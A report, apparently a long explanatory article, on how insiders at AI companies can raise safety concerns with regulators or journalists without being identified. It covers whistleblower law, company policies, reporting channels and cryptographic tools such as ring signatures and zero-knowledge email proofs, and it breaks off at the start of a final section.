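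Barclays' policy allowed the bank to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only if its whistleblowing team found the allegations both false and malicious. Staley believed they were, but the decision wasn't his, and he had an obvious conflict of interest because the letter was partly about him. The PRA also pointed out that the two letters might have the same author, so tracing the supposed shareholder could have exposed an employee.

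The PRA and Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined Staley a total of £642,430, about 14% of a year's pay. According to the Bank of England, Barclays agreed to report to both regulators each year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify anonymous whistleblowers. In December 2018, New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) gives the legal basis as unsafe and unsound conduct, because the bank had failed to put effective controls around its whistleblowing programme.

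None of these penalties relied on a general ban on unmasking. British regulators found that Staley broke a rule requiring senior bankers to act with due skill, care and diligence, but they did not find that he lacked integrity. AI executives have no comparable rule or regulator. If the head of an AI company in San Francisco tried to identify the author of such a letter, the author would probably have no claim unless the search led to retaliation or interfered with a report to an agency such as the SEC.

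### Personal phones and accounts

In California, an employer generally may not ask employees to hand over the password to their personal social media or open it in front of a manager. The state's Labor Code counts emails, texts and instant messages as social media, so the rule also covers Signal. An employer also may not punish someone for refusing an unlawful request. But it may request content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or law-breaking, if it uses the content only for that purpose. OpenAI could rely on this exception to defend the phone inspections it reportedly carried out in September 2026. Whether it would succeed might depend on how much of each phone the investigators looked at, because the exception covers only relevant messages.

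California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that applies to private employers, though courts weigh it against the employer's reasons for intruding. Federal law can make it illegal to open someone's personal email account without permission, even if the password is saved on a company laptop.

European employers have to justify more of the search. Under data protection law, they need a legal basis for reading personal messages and may not collect more than necessary. An employee's consent rarely counts, because it is hard to refuse an employer. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose employer had recorded his messages on a work account, including some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources. The court said Romanian judges should have checked whether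 he knew beforehand that the company might read his messages, whether it had a good enough reason and whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

### One search can have two purposes

An AI company can use the same search of its logs to look for stolen model weights, which is a legitimate aim, and to try to find out who complained to a regulator, which is much harder to defend.

Suppose an AI company learns that a competitor has details of its new training method. It finds that eight people copied files about the method to a personal device that month. One sold the details to the competitor. Another copied a single memo for California's attorney general because she believed the company had lied about the method's risks. The company had good reason to search, but now it also has her name, and her manager may decide she can't be trusted.

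What investigators look for, and what they do afterwards, is better evidence of a search's purpose than the stated reason. HomeStreet said it only wanted to understand an investigation, and Staley used a security team whose ordinary work included protecting the bank from outside threats. Investigators looking for stolen files should check for large transfers or contact with competitors. If they start by listing people who have criticised the company's safety record, or keep going once they know that a regulator was the only recipient, they are probably looking for a whistleblower.

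The same facts matter in court. In the example, the memo's author could argue that the company dismissed her because it had discovered her report. The company would answer that it dismissed everyone who copied files. Its records would show whether it had treated all eight people the same way.

### Possible limits on tracing

American law does not require AI companies to get outside approval before they unmask a source. A rule could require permission from an independent person, such as a retired judge, before a company links a name to a suspected safety disclosure. Approval might take days, and a thief can copy files in minutes, but security staff could still suspend an account, disconnect a device and preserve the logs immediately, without asking whether the owner is also a whistleblower. In an emergency, they could identify the person first and seek approval within two days. It would be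 harder to find a reviewer who can be trusted with the company's secrets but doesn't depend on its fees.

Managers named in a complaint should also have no control over the search. Staley bypassed Barclays' separate whistleblowing team by going straight to the security staff, who took his word that he had clearance. Under a better rule, security staff would refuse such a request until the team handling the complaint confirmed it in writing. At an AI company, a complaint about a rushed release may involve most of the senior executives, and they may be the only people who understand what leaked. They could still explain the technical details to the investigators, who would report the results to independent board members.

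A record of every trace would make it possible to check whether the company had followed these rules. Barclays' board learned of Staley's search only in early 2017, about half a year after it ended. There is a precedent in the yearly reports Barclays had to make to regulators under its *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirements*, although these covered searches only after they had happened. A spy could learn from such a record how the company detects theft, and anyone who stole it would have a list of suspected sources. The company could reduce both risks by recording who ordered each search, when and why, while keeping suspects' names and technical methods in a separate file that only an outside auditor may open. The record would also help a company defend itself if it were falsely accused of hunting for whistleblowers.

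Lawmakers could also bar companies from using watermarks, content credentials or the identifiers behind them to find a whistleblower. People may resist such marks if they also expose sources. Companies might object that a mark could be their best clue to who stole an unreleased model. The rule could therefore let investigators use a mark to confirm that a text came from the model, but require outside approval before they use it to identify a person. A ban limited to marks would still protect few sources, because the company could search its usage logs instead.

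## How can an insider report a concern without handing over a traceable document?

An insider can often report the facts and where the company keeps the record, without taking the document. An authority with legal powers can then get the original from the company. For example, an engineer could tell California's attorney general that a model failed a biological weapons test in March, that the company claimed in its published safety report that the model passed, and that the results are in the evaluation team's database. The engineer sends no copy that could be traced by its fingerprint and avoids the legal risk of taking files.

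### When a description is enough

Describing a document instead of handing it over works best when the recipient can force the company to produce it, which a regulator may be able to do but a journalist can't. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that EU rules in effect since July 2026 added powers to inspect companies and to impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

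The record also has to exist when the authority asks for it. A company may routinely delete old logs before anyone complains, so the record may be gone if the insider reports a year late. The description has to be specific too. OpenAI (2026) warns staff in its policy on raising concerns that it might not be able to investigate a report of misconduct that is too vague.

An insider who describes a document instead of handing it over loses some credibility, because officials can't see the exact words and date and must rely on the insider's memory and honesty. An official with many reports to read may start with the ones that include evidence. Small errors also matter more. If the insider says a test took place in March and it actually took place on 1 April, the company can truthfully answer that it ran no such test in March.

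Some concerns still need a document. A newspaper may refuse to publish a serious accusation on one person's word, and a regulator may arrive too late if a manager is already deleting results. Sometimes the wrongdoing is in the wording itself, as in an email telling staff to leave out a result. An insider in that position should ask a lawyer what they may lawfully keep, because American courts differ widely in how they treat copied files.

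Details that make a report convincing can also identify its author. If only six people know a file's name, a report that includes it narrows the possible authors to those six. If the authority then demands only that file, the company can tell what the report was about. The authority reveals much less by demanding more than it needs, such as every biological test from the past year. The company may still suspect a whistleblower, as HomeStreet did when the SEC asked for its accounting documents.

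### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Who learns the name | Legal protection | What others can force the recipient to reveal | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's anonymous line | Nobody, unless the details give it away | Depends on the employee's role, the concern and the country | A court or regulator can usually demand the report | Fix the problem, or delay a release |
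| Lawyer | The lawyer | Trade secret immunity for reporting a suspected violation, but seeking advice is not itself a protected report | Very little of the advice, but company files can lose their secrecy | Give advice, and report without naming the client |
| State or federal authority | Nobody, or a few officials | The best available in the US, if the law covers the person and the danger | A court may order disclosure in some cases | Demand records, and sometimes sue or fine |
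| EU AI Office's tool | Nobody, or a few officials | EU directive, mainly for people whose work contracts fall under EU law | Little if the report is anonymous | Demand information, investigate and fine |
| Support group | Its staff, or nobody | Usually none for the contact itself | Possibly its records, unless a lawyer's privilege covers them | Explain the options and find a lawyer or expert |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Usually none | Possibly its messages, in a lawsuit | Repeat the test, and raise the result with the company |
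| Journalist using SecureDrop | Nobody, unless the source gives a name | Little in the US, more in the EU and UK if certain conditions apply | Notes and devices in some cases, though SecureDrop stores little about the source | Investigate and publish |

Of the recipients outside the company, only authorities can demand the original document and also offer the insider strong legal protection. An insider could talk to a lawyer first and have the lawyer make the report, which also keeps the insider's name from the authority. The lawyer's duty of secrecy covers what the client says, but it doesn't normally make an existing company file privileged, so a file given to the lawyer may still end up before a court.

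A company can correct a safety report faster than any regulator, but telling the company first may be dangerous. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives two figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme. About 75% of people in successful cases in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have faced roughly six times the risk of retaliation, but the real ratio could be quite different. A higher risk still makes sense, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

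### Support groups

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit founded in Berlin in 2024 to help people inside the leading AI companies. It connects them with specialised organisations and with lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants for legal defence. It also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure whether they have found a problem. The insider asks a question anonymously, without confidential details, and helps choose the independent experts who answer it.

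Psst, another non-profit, offers a digital "safe" for encrypted information. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU rules, users can ask for legal advice or choose to hear from Psst only if other people deposit similar concerns. Waiting for a second person makes a report more credible and gives the company more than one possible source to consider. But it delays the report, and nobody else may come forward.

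Several European countries fund their own help for whistleblowers. Belgium's Federal Institute for Human Rights, for example, offers legal, psychological and financial support. The EU directive protects people who help a whistleblower, but Koivula and Koch point out that this protection does not extend to support organisations.

Not all of these groups are on friendly terms with the companies. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

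### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can use it, and so can people connected to other AI systems that the office supervises directly. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible.

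The user writes a report in any official EU language and may attach documents, though the form also works without them. The tool then provides a secure inbox. Through it, according to the European Commission, the user can follow the case and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The office aims to reply in stages:

- within seven working days, it confirms that it has the report
- within 14 working days, it says whether the matter falls within its powers
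- within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it explains what it has done

Pingen adds that the system uses certified encryption and that only some staff can read the reports. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says three staff members receive them and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI calls the protections promising but couldn't verify them in practice. It also advised the office on the tool's policies, so it isn't wholly independent.

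The tool seems to run on Integrity Line, the software behind OpenAI's own hotline, judging by the link in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The two services may therefore look alike to a user, but they differ in an important way because different people read the reports.

Choosing the wrong form could be a serious mistake, because the office also has a separate complaints tool, which the European Commission says requires a name and contact details. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps complaint files for ten years after a case closes and that the company under complaint can get access. Neither rule comes from the whistleblower tool. A third channel is for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

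A researcher in California can also use the tool but would have to rely on anonymity, because neither the EU directive nor SB 53 would normally protect the report. AIWI suggests that some Americans could also gain protection by reporting separately to the SEC if the company misled its shareholders. Koivula and Koch find it unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally, so the office might not be able to act on a report about one.

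The tool has no public track record yet. *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a post by the training company AI CERTs, says the Commission had published no usage figures by early 2026. It says a similar tool, under the EU's competition rules for large online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. If the AI Act tool attracts about as many, three staff should be able to read every report carefully, but without published cases, an insider has little reason to trust it.

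### The companies' own policies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one in January 2026. The policy covers contractors as well as employees. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. The policy also allows them to go to an outside authority, such as California's attorney general or Congress, without telling the company first.

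OpenAI's policy has one procedure for misconduct and another for AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally give an update within 30, and it may open a formal investigation. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the new deadlines, but the policy sets them only for misconduct.

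The label on a report therefore matters. An engineer who writes that a model seems too dangerous to release is raising a safety concern, but one who writes that the company knowingly published a false safety report is alleging misconduct, and the deadlines apply. The same policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) says in a summary of the policy that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, except for disclosures the law protects.

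AIWI found that the new version addressed eight of its 13 recommendations at least in part. Among other gaps, the policy doesn't commit the company to the monthly updates on internal reports that SB 53 requires. It also has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and only its EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before the company shares their identity more widely.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Anonymous reports go through an outside service to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. The officer is well placed to understand a complaint but may have approved the decision it criticises. Anthropic has promised internal and external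 reviews of how well the policy works, and AIWI thinks it was the first AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its system.

| Company | Published policy, January 2026 | Quality score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Partly | 4.7 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored each item out of 10. They predate both policies described above. Google's top score shows that a company can have reasonable rules without letting outsiders read them. xAI also said in the institute's survey of the companies, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had a policy but kept it private.

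A score for a written whistleblowing policy is weak evidence of what happens to the people who use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developer Z.ai, and urged Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up and publicise a policy.

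### SecureDrop and what journalists should do

SecureDrop is free software that lets a newsroom receive messages and files from people it can't identify. The newsroom runs its own server. Sources reach it through Tor, a network that relays each connection through several computers so that none of them has the addresses of both ends. Each source gets a random codename to use when they come back for a reply. Journalists open the files on a computer that stays offline.

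The newsroom owns the server, so no email or phone company has a list of who contacted it. The Guardian took a different approach in 2025 with a messaging service it developed with the University of Cambridge. Every copy of its news app regularly sends encrypted data, so a message to a reporter looks like the traffic from any other reader's phone.

Neither system protects a source from a careless journalist. The Intercept's mistakes with Winner's report suggest some rules for anyone who receives a leak:

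- **Confirm the fact without sending the document.** A reporter can ask a company whether its model failed a biological test before release. A photograph of the page could show the company which copy leaked.
- **Keep images and exact wording out of print.** Either may carry a fingerprint.
- **Find the same fact elsewhere.** A former employee may confirm it, or an outside evaluator may get the same result from the released model. The article can then rely on that evidence, and the company has more than one possible explanation for how the reporter knew.

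The Perugia Principles, a set of guidelines for journalists who work with whistleblowers, encourage publishing original documents where it is possible and safe, so that readers can judge the evidence for themselves. Readers of a paraphrase have to trust the newspaper. But a paraphrase is usually the better choice for an internal memo from an AI company, because each recipient may have been sent a different version.

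The law gives journalists only partial protection. California's shield law prevents a court from holding them in contempt for refusing to name a source, but no federal statute does the same. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones searched the home of the Washington Post's Hannah Natanson and took her phone and computers. An AI company cannot search a journalist's home itself, so it would have to persuade a court to order disclosure or persuade prosecutors that a crime had taken place.

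### What encryption cannot hide

An encrypted channel protects a message on its way to the recipient but doesn't erase existing records, such as the log entry made when the source opened the test results. An employer that monitors a work laptop may also see that the laptop connected to Tor, even though the employer can't read the traffic.

Encryption also can't increase the number of people who could have been the source. If only four people know about a test, the company has four suspects however the news got out. Discussing a concern openly can narrow the list further. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary conversation first, which is often the quickest way to solve a problem. But if one of the four has objected in a meeting and an anonymous report makes the same objection a week later, managers will probably guess who wrote it.

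### An evaluator and a missing test result

Suppose Ines works at a large AI company in San Francisco, where she tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. In one of her team's tests, a model gives beginners substantial help. The company releases the model and states in its safety report that it found no such help in its tests. Eighteen people have opened the test results. Ines has asked her manager why the report left them out, and he told her that later tests were more reliable.

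Ines contacts a lawyer through AIWI and describes what she saw, without sending any files. The lawyer asks whether there could be an innocent explanation, since the company may have changed the model after the test or found a flaw in the method. Ines asks Third Opinion, in general terms, whether a safety report would normally mention a result that later tests contradicted. The experts say it would. One of them might still recognise the situation, because few companies run tests of this kind.

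Ines chooses to report to the attorney general, who can demand the results. The company's hotline could lead to a quick correction, but her manager would probably recognise the complaint. A newspaper would offer her little legal protection, and the EU tool would offer her anonymity but no protection from an American employer. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the act's whistleblower protections for people in her position. Her main risk now is legal. The act excuses a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so she needs reasonable cause to believe that this statement did not meet both conditions.

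Ines's lawyer sends the first report without her name. It identifies the model, describes what the test measured and found, quotes the conflicting sentence from the public safety report, and names the database that holds the results. It separates what Ines saw from what she suspects, and includes the manager's explanation because an investigator would soon hear it anyway.

She hesitates to include an executive's remark, made at a meeting of six people, that the result would delay the release. The remark is her best evidence that the company left the result out deliberately, but including it would reduce the anonymity set from 18 people to six. The lawyer advises her to leave it out of the first report and offer it later if the office agrees not to repeat it to the company. Without the remark, the report is weaker and the office may put it aside.

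Two months later, the office asks through the lawyer who decided what went into the safety report. Ines names the team responsible but says she doesn't know who made the final decision. The office then demands all of the company's biological test results for the past year, along with drafts of its safety reports. This gets it the original from the company's own system, which is better evidence than a copy from Ines would have been.

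The office still needs somebody who can tell whether the later tests were more reliable. According to Ganz and Koch, the office has said it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey of employees at leading AI companies, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents.

The company can infer from the demand that someone has probably complained. Investigators may question all 18 people, perhaps starting with Ines because she had already asked about the result. She should talk to her lawyer before she answers, because a false statement could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. If it dismisses her because it suspects she reported, she can sue under California law, but she may be out of work until the case ends.

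If the company can't find the results, Ines's report becomes much harder to prove. The access log may still show that the file existed, and the other 17 people could confirm what was in it. If none of them agrees to, the office may ask her to testify under her own name.

Ines would be in a much weaker position if she worked for an outside evaluation organisation, because SB 53 would not protect her and a non-disclosure agreement might forbid the report. Her lawyer would have to read that agreement before she reported anything.

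## Can cryptography prove that a source is genuine without naming them?

Unlike Ines, who had a lawyer to vouch for her, a source who writes directly to a journalist or a regulator has nobody to confirm that they are an insider. The recipient may doubt it, since anyone can invent a failed safety test. A photograph of a staff badge would help, but it would also tell the recipient the source's name, which the employer could then learn through a court order, a theft or a careless remark.

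With the right software, a source can sign a message to prove that they belong to a group, such as a company's staff, without revealing which member they are. The mathematics is sound, but the employer may also read the message, and may know that only two people could have written it.

### Ring signatures

An ordinary digital signature identifies the person who made it. A group signature, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, shows only that some member of a group signed. But a manager sets up the group and can reveal the signer, and at a company the manager would probably be the employer.

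*How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, introduced the ring signature, which needs no group manager. Its example is a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. Each member of the ring needs a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a number, and a private key, which only that member has and can use to unscramble it.

Take a ring of five officials in which official 3 is the source. Her software goes through these steps:

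1. It collects the five public keys. The other four officials don't have to agree and may never find out.
2. It computes a hash of the message to use as an encryption key, *k*, and picks a random starting number, *v*.
3. For each of the other four officials, it picks a random number *x* and scrambles it with that official's public key to get *y*.
4. It works out the one value of *y*₃ that closes the ring. Starting from *v*, it mixes in *y*₁ and encrypts the result with *k*, then does the same with *y*₂ and so on. After *y*₅ it has to arrive back at *v*.
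5. It unscrambles *y*₃ with her private key to get *x*₃. An outsider who has none of the five private keys gets stuck here.

The signature consists of the five public keys, *v* and the five *x* numbers. The ring closes if

*E*ₖ(*y*₅ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₄ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₃ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₂ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*))))) = *v*

where *E*ₖ means encryption with the key *k*, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit.

To check the signature, the journalist scrambles each *x* with the matching public key and sees whether the ring closes. If it does, one of the five officials signed this exact message. The journalist does not learn which one, whether the message is true, or whether an earlier message from the same ring had the same author. From the signature alone, nobody has a better than 1 in 5 chance of identifying the signer. More computing power would not help, because any of the five would have been equally likely to produce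 the same signature.

The source can keep the option of proving later that she signed the message, perhaps after the prime minister loses power. Her software generates the other officials' numbers from a secret seed, which she can publish as proof. But an employer who found the seed on her laptop could also prove that she signed.

A journalist can also publish the signature so that readers can check it, but doing so proves to the employer that the leak came from a member of the ring. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* describes a version that convinces the journalist but that the journalist cannot use to convince anyone else.

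Signing for a large ring takes little computation, since each extra member adds only one or two multiplications. But the signature grows with the ring, and for 3,000 employees with 2,048-bit keys it would be about 1.6 megabytes.

Getting the keys is the harder problem. Many software engineers have public keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, but most other staff have none that an outsider could match to a name. If the company issued the keys and kept copies, it could not use the copies to work out who had made a signature, but it could use them to forge one. Its logs might also show who had looked up 3,000 colleagues' keys. The company could also give each employee a slightly different list of keys, and because a signature includes that list, the list would identify the signer.

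### Proving employment with an email

Most companies' mail servers add a signature called DKIM to outgoing emails to help stop spam and forgeries. *KeyForge* (2019) explains that DKIM also unintentionally lets anyone who obtains a leaked email prove that it is genuine.

Showing a signed email to a journalist would reveal the sender. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the source convince the journalist that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "I have an email that this company's server signed, and the sender's address ends in the company's domain".

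*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system called ZK Email. The user's computer checks the server's signature, checks that the text matches what the server signed, and picks out the parts the user wants to reveal. It then produces a proof that it did all this correctly. On a recent MacBook Pro, making a proof took 4 to 33 seconds, depending on the software and the length of the email, and checking one took 0.2 to 6 seconds.

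Having received an email from a company doesn't prove that someone works there, because customers and job applicants receive them too. Sending a confirmation link to the person's work address, as many websites do, is risky because the employer can read that mailbox. In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built several alternatives with Psst, the non-profit that runs a digital safe for whistleblowers. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes three of them. The table also includes StealthNote, an app for anonymous posts by employees (Lisa A., *StealthNote*, 2025).

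| Method | What the source does | What the employer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Email code (Harvard) | Sends a randomly generated grocery list from their work address to their personal one | The email, which stays in its records |
| LinkedIn check (Harvard) | Proves that LinkedIn has already verified their work address | Nothing, if the source uses their own device and network |
| Network check (Harvard) | Contacts Psst from the office network, disguised as a visit to a large website | A connection to that website |
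| Google sign-in (StealthNote) | Signs in with a work account that Google hosts | The sign-in, if it manages the account |

The LinkedIn check is probably the safest of these, because the source verified the address earlier for an ordinary reason. Former employees can use it too, if they verified the address before they left. The network check is easier to fool, since visitors also use office Wi-Fi. Google and Amazon also stopped allowing this kind of disguise on their networks in 2018.

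Some of these methods require the source to trust an outsider with their identity. In the grocery list method, the source uploads the whole email, so the verifying server can see the address. StealthNote makes its proof in the user's browser and reveals only the company's domain and a hash of the message. But Google puts that hash into the sign-in token, so Google could match a published post to an account if it kept a record.

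The most widely used system based on sign-in tokens is zkLogin, which authorises cryptocurrency payments and has handled more than 7.6 million transactions. In *Analysis and Vulnerabilities in zkLogin*, Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog (2026) found serious weaknesses in it without breaking the zero-knowledge proof. Celi explains in *zkLogin*, a post about the work, that the system accepted malformed tokens, including some that listed the same field twice with different values. Two programs could therefore read one token as belonging to different people. Many users also send their token to an outside service that makes the proof for them and can see who they are. If a whistleblowing tool were built this way, that service would have a list of its sources.

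The employer also has some control over email proofs. Its mail server can sign any email, so the employer could fabricate one to plant a false story and then discredit the journalist who published it. The employer could also publish its old signing keys each time it changed them, which Londhe and colleagues say typically happens every 6 to 24 months. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a proof based on an old email would no longer show that it was genuine.

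### Proving that a redacted document is genuine

ZK Email can also show that a quotation comes from a real email. If an executive emailed "leave the March result out of the report", a source could reveal that sentence and the company's domain, hide everything else, and prove that the company's server signed the whole email.

A simpler method works if the signer prepares the document for redaction. The signer's software adds a random number to each paragraph, hashes each paragraph separately and signs the list of hashes. A source can then show one paragraph with its random number and give only the hashes of the others. Without the random numbers, a reader could guess a short hidden paragraph and check the guess against its hash. However, the source has to reveal the original signature, which may identify the copy, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can keep the signature hidden.

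Proofs about pictures need to be more flexible, because cropping or resizing changes the whole file. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) lists PhotoProof, which proves that an image was made from an original using only permitted edits. Such a proof could start from the signature that images with content credentials already have.

Most of the evidence at an AI company, such as tables of test results and internal wiki pages, has no digital signature, and some mail systems do not sign messages between colleagues. A proof also can't show that the redaction is fair. A source could reveal "the model failed" and hide "but we fixed the problem in April", so a careful journalist would ask to see the surrounding text in private.

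The employer can still search its mail server for the quoted words. If the email went to nine people, the source is probably one of them.

### Waiting for a second report

Matching escrow keeps a report sealed until another person makes a similar one. It addresses the fear of going first, which stops many people from reporting. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* says Psst loosely modelled its safe on Callisto, a service that matches sexual assault reports against the same person.

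Users can tag a deposit with their organisation, department and type of concern, and Psst says its lawyers currently compare these tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to confirm it and then contacts each person separately. Neither learns who the other is. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that Psst was developing software to automate the matching.

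The Harvard lab's prototype, the Rendezvous Protocol, matches reports without letting anyone read them before a match is found. The source's device encrypts the report for a chosen recipient, such as a lawyer, and splits the result among several independent servers. In the classic form of this technique, the secret is the height where a random line crosses an axis, and each server gets one other point on the line. Any two points are enough to determine the line, while a single point fits every possible height. When a second report arrives with the same company and issue, the servers send their pieces to the recipient, who combines them to decrypt both reports. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue.

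A matching report may never arrive. If six people know about a danger, one deposits a report, and each of the other five has a 10% chance of doing the same, the chance of a match is 41%. Without a match the report stays sealed, which could be disastrous if the company is about to release a dangerous model. An escrow should therefore let the source set a date after which a lawyer may open the report without a match. In Psst's first year, about 100 people asked for help and 55 used a test version of the safe. The safe had produced at least one match, but most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away.

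The employer could also file a decoy. An investigator who works for the company can pass any employment check and deposit a vague report about "AI safety". If a lawyer then calls about a match, the company learns that somebody else has reported. Lawyers can spot some decoys by asking detailed questions before they confirm anything, which is a good reason to keep people involved in the matching.

A second source does not make the first any harder to find. If the company learns that two people in a group of six reported, rather than one, the chance that any given member is a source rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3.

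### When only six people knew

No proof of membership can hide a source among people who could not have known what the message says. Here is what happens to a source who proves that they are one of 3,000 employees and then adds details:

| What the message contains | Employees who could have written it | Chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| No inside information | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The result of a safety test | 60 | 1.7% |
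| A remark from a meeting about the test | 6 | 17% |
| The remark, and a figure from a file that two of the six opened | 2 | 50% |

The cryptography works perfectly in every row, but the employer doesn't need to break it.

A source reporting a remark from a six-person meeting may do just as well with a ring of those six as with a ring of 3,000. If the employer already knows who attended, the larger ring gives no extra protection, while the smaller one shows the journalist that the message comes from someone who was there. But a small ring is dangerous if the employer doesn't know who heard the remark, because publishing the signature would reveal who they were.

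It is usually better for the source to show a journalist the proof and the full story in private, and for the journalist to publish only what 60 people knew. To hide that they are in contact, they need a channel such as SecureDrop or *Express* (2019). *Express* is a design for private messaging that, like the Guardian's app, hides real messages among dummy messages sent by ordinary users.

### When an inspection gives the source away

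A regulator that acts on a report can make the company suspect a whistleblower, as the SEC's request for documents did at HomeStreet. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose choosing which company to inspect partly at random, so that an inspection is weaker evidence that someone reported the company.

In this method, the regulator counts the reports about each company, adds random noise to each count, inspects the company with the highest result and then resets that company's count. The amount of noise depends on a number, *δ*, that limits what a company can learn. Whatever rule the company uses to decide whether a particular report exists, its rate of correct detections can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most *δ*. If *δ* is 0.1, a company that starts out 50% sure that the report exists can raise its chance of guessing correctly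 to 55% at most. The limit applies to a single report, so it triples for a person who files three.

Richter and Kusner also prove that a simpler method, in which the regulator sometimes ignores the reports and picks a company at random, performs badly. To give the same protection, the regulator would have to pick at random nearly every time. With ten companies and a *δ* of 0.1, it would miss the most-reported company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it always picked at random.

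Their own method works well only when there are many reports. With monthly inspections for a year and the same *δ*, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of at least 5.4 reports. If one of two companies has a single report against it and the other has none, the reported company's chance of ranking first is only about 55%, compared with 50% if neither had a report. A regulator with hundreds of reports could still find the worst offender, but the EU's similar tool for online platforms received only 20 in a year. With so few, a regulator would choose almost at random and sometimes ignore an urgent warning.

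The researchers have tested the method only in simulations. They warn that it does not protect against access logs or inspections that are too narrow.

### False reports and stolen accounts

A membership proof shows that a message's sender belongs to a particular group, but not that the message is true. An employee with a grudge could invent a failed test and still prove that they work at the company. Journalists and regulators face the same problem with sources whose names they know, and they deal with it by checking the facts. Readers may wrongly take "cryptographically verified" to mean that somebody has checked the story.

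Anyone who breaks into an employee's mailbox can produce the same proof as the employee, and so can the personal email provider that receives the grocery list. Trapp reports that, in Psst's experience, outsiders rarely pose as insiders at large technology companies, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out most false reports. That may change if a proof becomes enough to get a story published, because a competitor would then have a reason to fake one. A recipient can reduce the risk by asking for two independent proofs, such as a LinkedIn check and an email code, and by asking questions that only an insider could answer.

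Ring signatures also let one person pose as several, because nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. Some systems prevent this by giving each member a code that stays the same whenever they use it. But Londhe and colleagues warn that a mail server that has seen the original email may be able to connect the code to its owner.

The most serious objection is that nobody can be held responsible for a malicious report. An executive falsely accused of hiding a test result can't sue the author. Innocent members of the ring may also come under suspicion for a message they never saw, and they can't prove they didn't sign it unless the signer helps them. A group signature would solve this by letting a designated "group manager" identify the author. That power could be split between, say, a judge and a whistleblower organisation, but a source would then have to trust them to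 resist pressure. For reports to a regulator, anonymity without a group manager seems the better choice, because an investigation can clear the executive before anything becomes public. The case for it is weaker when the author publishes the accusation directly, as on StealthNote.

### What a source could use today

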